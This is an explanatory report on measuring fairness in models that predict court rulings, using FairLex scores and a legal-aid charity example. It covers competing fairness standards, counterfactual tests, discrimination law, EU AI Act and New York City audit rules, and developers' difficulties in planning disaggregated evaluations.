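Model 1 has an accuracy gap of 15 points, yet the charity turns away the same share of good complaints in both groups. The extra errors lead the charity to take on hopeless cases, which costs it money. Model 2 has an accuracy gap of only 3 points but makes the charity reject 40% of good complaints against the other states. Model 2 therefore looks fairer on accuracy even though it does more harm. No realistic model can equalise every measure when base rates differ, so the evaluator has to choose the metric by asking which errors hurt people.

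The test data also differ from the charity's cases. FairLex uses the facts as the court wrote them in its judgments, whereas the charity has only the applicant's account, and many of the complaints it receives would never reach a full judgment. The gap could be larger, smaller or reversed among the charity's applicants. To find out, the charity could record the model's predictions for new applicants without acting on them and compare them with the eventual rulings, though these may take years.

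### Four standards of fairness

FairLex defines fairness as equal performance for every group. Chalkidis and colleagues contrast this with giving each group equal resources, such as the same number of training examples. They argue that people in legal proceedings need a model that works for them, and that a model that works better for some groups will probably widen existing differences between the groups. The definition is easy to check because it requires only the test scores. Its main weakness is that even the best possible model can perform unequally when one group's cases are harder to predict.

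A second standard asks whether each group gets the best accuracy achievable for its cases. A third looks at the worst-off group, and requires either that its score reach a minimum or that it be as high as possible. Three FairLex models for the European Court show how these standards can disagree. The scores are macro-F1, worked out from the averages and disparities in the paper:

| Model | Higher-scoring states | Lower-scoring states | Gap |
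|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 61.5 | 44.9 | 16.6 |
| BERT, group DRO | 60.2 | 49.8 | 10.4 |
| Simple program based on word frequencies | 49.8 | 43.8 | 6.0 |

Equal performance favours the word-frequency program. The worst-off group does best with group DRO, the training method that gives more weight to groups with high losses. If the eastern states are the higher-scoring group in all three rows, the best available result for each group would come from using standard training for eastern states and group DRO for the others. That would leave a gap of 11.7 points. It would also mean that two applicants with the same facts could get different predictions because the charity had used a different model for each. (The table only illustrates the standards. When Santosh and Chowdhury repeated the comparison in 2025, group DRO increased the gap.)

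The second standard separates hard cases from neglected ones, but nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so a developer can always say that a group's cases are simply hard. That claim is more convincing if the developer has trained a model on many more of those cases and seen no improvement. Even then, the limit may come from an earlier injustice, for example if poor applicants couldn't afford the lawyers or medical reports that would have made their facts clearer.

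A minimum score is practical because the charity knows when to stop using the model for a group. But someone has to decide where to set it, and two groups can both pass even when the gap between their scores is large. Choosing the model whose lowest group score is highest avoids having to set a minimum, but one small group with a very uncertain score could then determine the choice.

On a fourth view, fairness is a property of decisions and their effects, so a model's scores matter only insofar as they influence these. If the charity's staff reread every application that the model rejects, a high error rate does much less harm. Equal error rates can also have unequal effects. Suppose the charity wrongly turns away 10% of applicants with good complaints from each of two countries, but only one country has other sources of legal aid. Those turned away from the other country lose far more.

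Accurate predictions can also contribute to unfairness. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that past rulings tend to reflect biases in society and in the courts, and that their labels are correct only according to the judges' interpretation of the law. If a court has been too sceptical of one group's complaints, a model that predicts its rulings perfectly will lead the charity to turn those people away as well.

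A model's effects appear only once people use it, and one model can have thousands of uses, so developers also need something to check before release. They can use a gap in scores for this, but it is direct evidence of unfairness only under the first standard. The other standards also require knowledge of what a better model could do, an agreed minimum, or facts about how people use the predictions.

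### Closing a gap by making the model worse

The word-frequency program has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest score for both groups of states. If fairness means equal performance, switching from BERT to this program would make the charity fairer, although no applicant would get better predictions. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Chalkidis and colleagues write that the word-frequency programs had lower scores and larger disparities than BERT. Their table shows this for nine of the ten attributes, all except respondent state.

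Someone who values equality can reply that it is one aim among several. They could reject any change that lowers the worst group's score, which would rule out the word-frequency program and allow group DRO. Compared with standard training, group DRO raised the lower score by 4.9 points and reduced the higher one by 1.3, so the gap narrowed mostly because the lower score rose.

A stronger reply applies when people compete. Suppose the charity can fund only 100 cases and picks those with the highest predicted chance of success. The model gives strong complaints against eastern states a 95% chance. It is less certain about other states, so equally strong complaints there get 70%, and all 100 places go to applicants with complaints against eastern states. Making the model less certain about eastern states would then help the other applicants, but the charity would lose more cases overall. Here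 one group's advantage harms the other, which is not true of, say, a program that translates judgments.

A rule against gaps might also lead developers to improve their models for the worse-served group. This seems unlikely if the rule concerns only the gap, because weakening a model is usually cheaper than collecting better data.

### Changing only the name of the state

Instead of comparing different cases, an evaluator could take a complaint about a Hungarian prison, change the country to Sweden, replace the names of the towns and courts to match, and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the model is responding to the country. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct ruling, and neither version can be harder because of its facts. But this is a different question from whether the model is less accurate for some applicants. Suppose 80% of cases against eastern states and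 20% of those against other states end in a violation:

| Model | Accuracy, eastern states | Accuracy, other states | Predictions that change when the state is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the state but does badly on unusual legal questions, which are more common in cases against other states | 90% | 70% | None |
| Always predicts a violation by eastern states and never by others | 80% | 80% | All |

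The model in the first row passes the paired test, although it serves one group of applicants much worse. Slicing by state reveals no problem with the model in the second row, although that model's output doesn't depend on what happened to the applicant.

A prediction that changes when the country's name is swapped isn't always a mistake. If the court has already found that a country's prisons are badly overcrowded, the country's name is evidence about the conditions described in a new complaint. The test can't show whether the charity should use that evidence, because that depends on which standards it should follow. Swapping names can also produce implausible cases, such as Taiwan invading China.

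The test can also miss indirect clues. A complaint against Hungary differs from one against Sweden in its legal procedures, the history of the case and the way the lawyer writes. If the evaluator changes only the names, the model may still respond to these other clues. Changing everything that depends on the country would produce a different case, and the comparison would lose its main advantage, which is that the case stays the same.

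### Direct and indirect discrimination

In law, a lower score is not in itself discrimination. Chalkidis and colleagues explain in an appendix to the FairLex paper that EU law prohibits direct discrimination in certain fields, such as employment and the supply of goods and services. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of sex, racial or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, or age.

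A gap between two slices doesn't show that anyone in a comparable situation received better treatment, because the cases in each slice differ in many ways. A paired test comes closer to showing this. Respondent state is also not on the list of protected characteristics, so even a model that relied on it would not be discriminating directly on one of those grounds.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The charity's rule of rejecting anyone whose complaint the model expects to fail is apparently neutral. If it led the charity to turn away good complaints from one ethnic group more often, the error rates would be relevant evidence. A court would still need to know how many people lost help as a result, and whether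 the charity could have chosen its clients in a less harmful way.

US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the defendant has to justify it.

Equal accuracy is not a defence against either kind of claim, because a model could be 90% accurate for both men and women while all its errors about women led to rejection and all its errors about men led to acceptance. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that algorithms often make distinctions that look neutral but correlate with a protected group. These distinctions are hard to challenge as direct discrimination, and indirect discrimination by an algorithm is also hard to prove.

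### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 10, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires an examination of the data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act's introductory text, also published by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the data should have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used. These duties concern the data, and Article 10 sets no maximum gap in accuracy, though Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.

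Whether a model that predicts rulings counts as high-risk depends on who uses it. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small-claims cases. A charity choosing its clients is not a judicial authority, so this entry would not cover its model. The entry would probably cover the same model if a national court in the EU used it to help decide cases.

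None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were taking longer than planned to write. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by then.

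The European Union's July regulation also widened a permission that matters for disaggregated evaluation. Developers and users of AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also secure the sensitive data, delete them once the bias is corrected and keep other parties from accessing them. The restriction on access may rule out some versions of the trusted third party that Xin and colleagues suggested. For systems that are not high-risk, the permission creates no duty to look for bias.

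New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of selection rates rather than accuracy. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion need an independent bias audit less than a year old, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. These ratios don't show whether the tool chose well, since random selection would bring them close to 1 and a tool that always chose the best candidates might have low ones.

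US guidance on medical devices is closer to the splits in this report. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices test them on data representing the intended patients and report performance by subgroup, such as by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

### What developers found hard

Laws and standards leave most of the choices to the people who build a system. Madaio and colleagues interviewed product managers and then held workshops in which their teams planned a disaggregated evaluation, which seven of the ten teams completed. The study covers only the planning of evaluations, but the teams' difficulties closely match the steps from a gap to a claim of unfairness.

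Some teams had a standard metric, such as word error rate for speech recognition, but most did not. One team measured its text-prediction system by how often users accepted a suggestion, though a team member pointed out that usage doesn't show whether the system achieved anything worthwhile for users. A team working on fraud detection faced conflicting demands from government auditors, who wanted a strict model, and money-transfer companies, who didn't want to flag their own clients. The team let the companies, which were its customers, choose the metric. The people whose payments the system might block took no part in the discussion.

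Teams wanted to consult affected people and outside experts about which groups to examine, but they usually had no way to do so and relied on their own experience. Company privacy rules also limited the collection of demographic information, so several teams considered asking colleagues for theirs. One participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". The EU's wider permission to process sensitive data may ease the legal side of this problem, but teams would still need a representative sample.

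Teams disagreed most when deciding which groups to put first. They considered how severe the harm was, but also how easily they could fix a gap (mentioned by three of the seven teams), how bad it would look in the press and which markets mattered most to the company. One participant gave the example of British English, which the team could improve quickly, though its speakers are not a neglected group. Another worried that releasing a productivity tool years later in less profitable languages would widen existing differences in opportunity. Participants asked for company-wide lists of groups to consider, shared datasets and a budget.

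*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes leaderboards that users can slice, which would let people choosing a model make some of these choices instead of benchmark designers. Users could also give some topics more weight than others. The paper analyses 135,634 votes from LMArena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, so the overall ranking largely reflected what developers ask. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

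These slices group prompts by topic, so a slice of health prompts doesn't represent a group of patients. The metric also doesn't measure harm directly. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, voters who could have picked it did so only 74% of the time. The ten people who tried the interface included AI engineers, a data analyst and a lecturer, so it gave more control to people who build or choose systems and none to the people the systems are used on. The paper warns that users may pick slices that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases, much as the product teams' priorities followed their customers.
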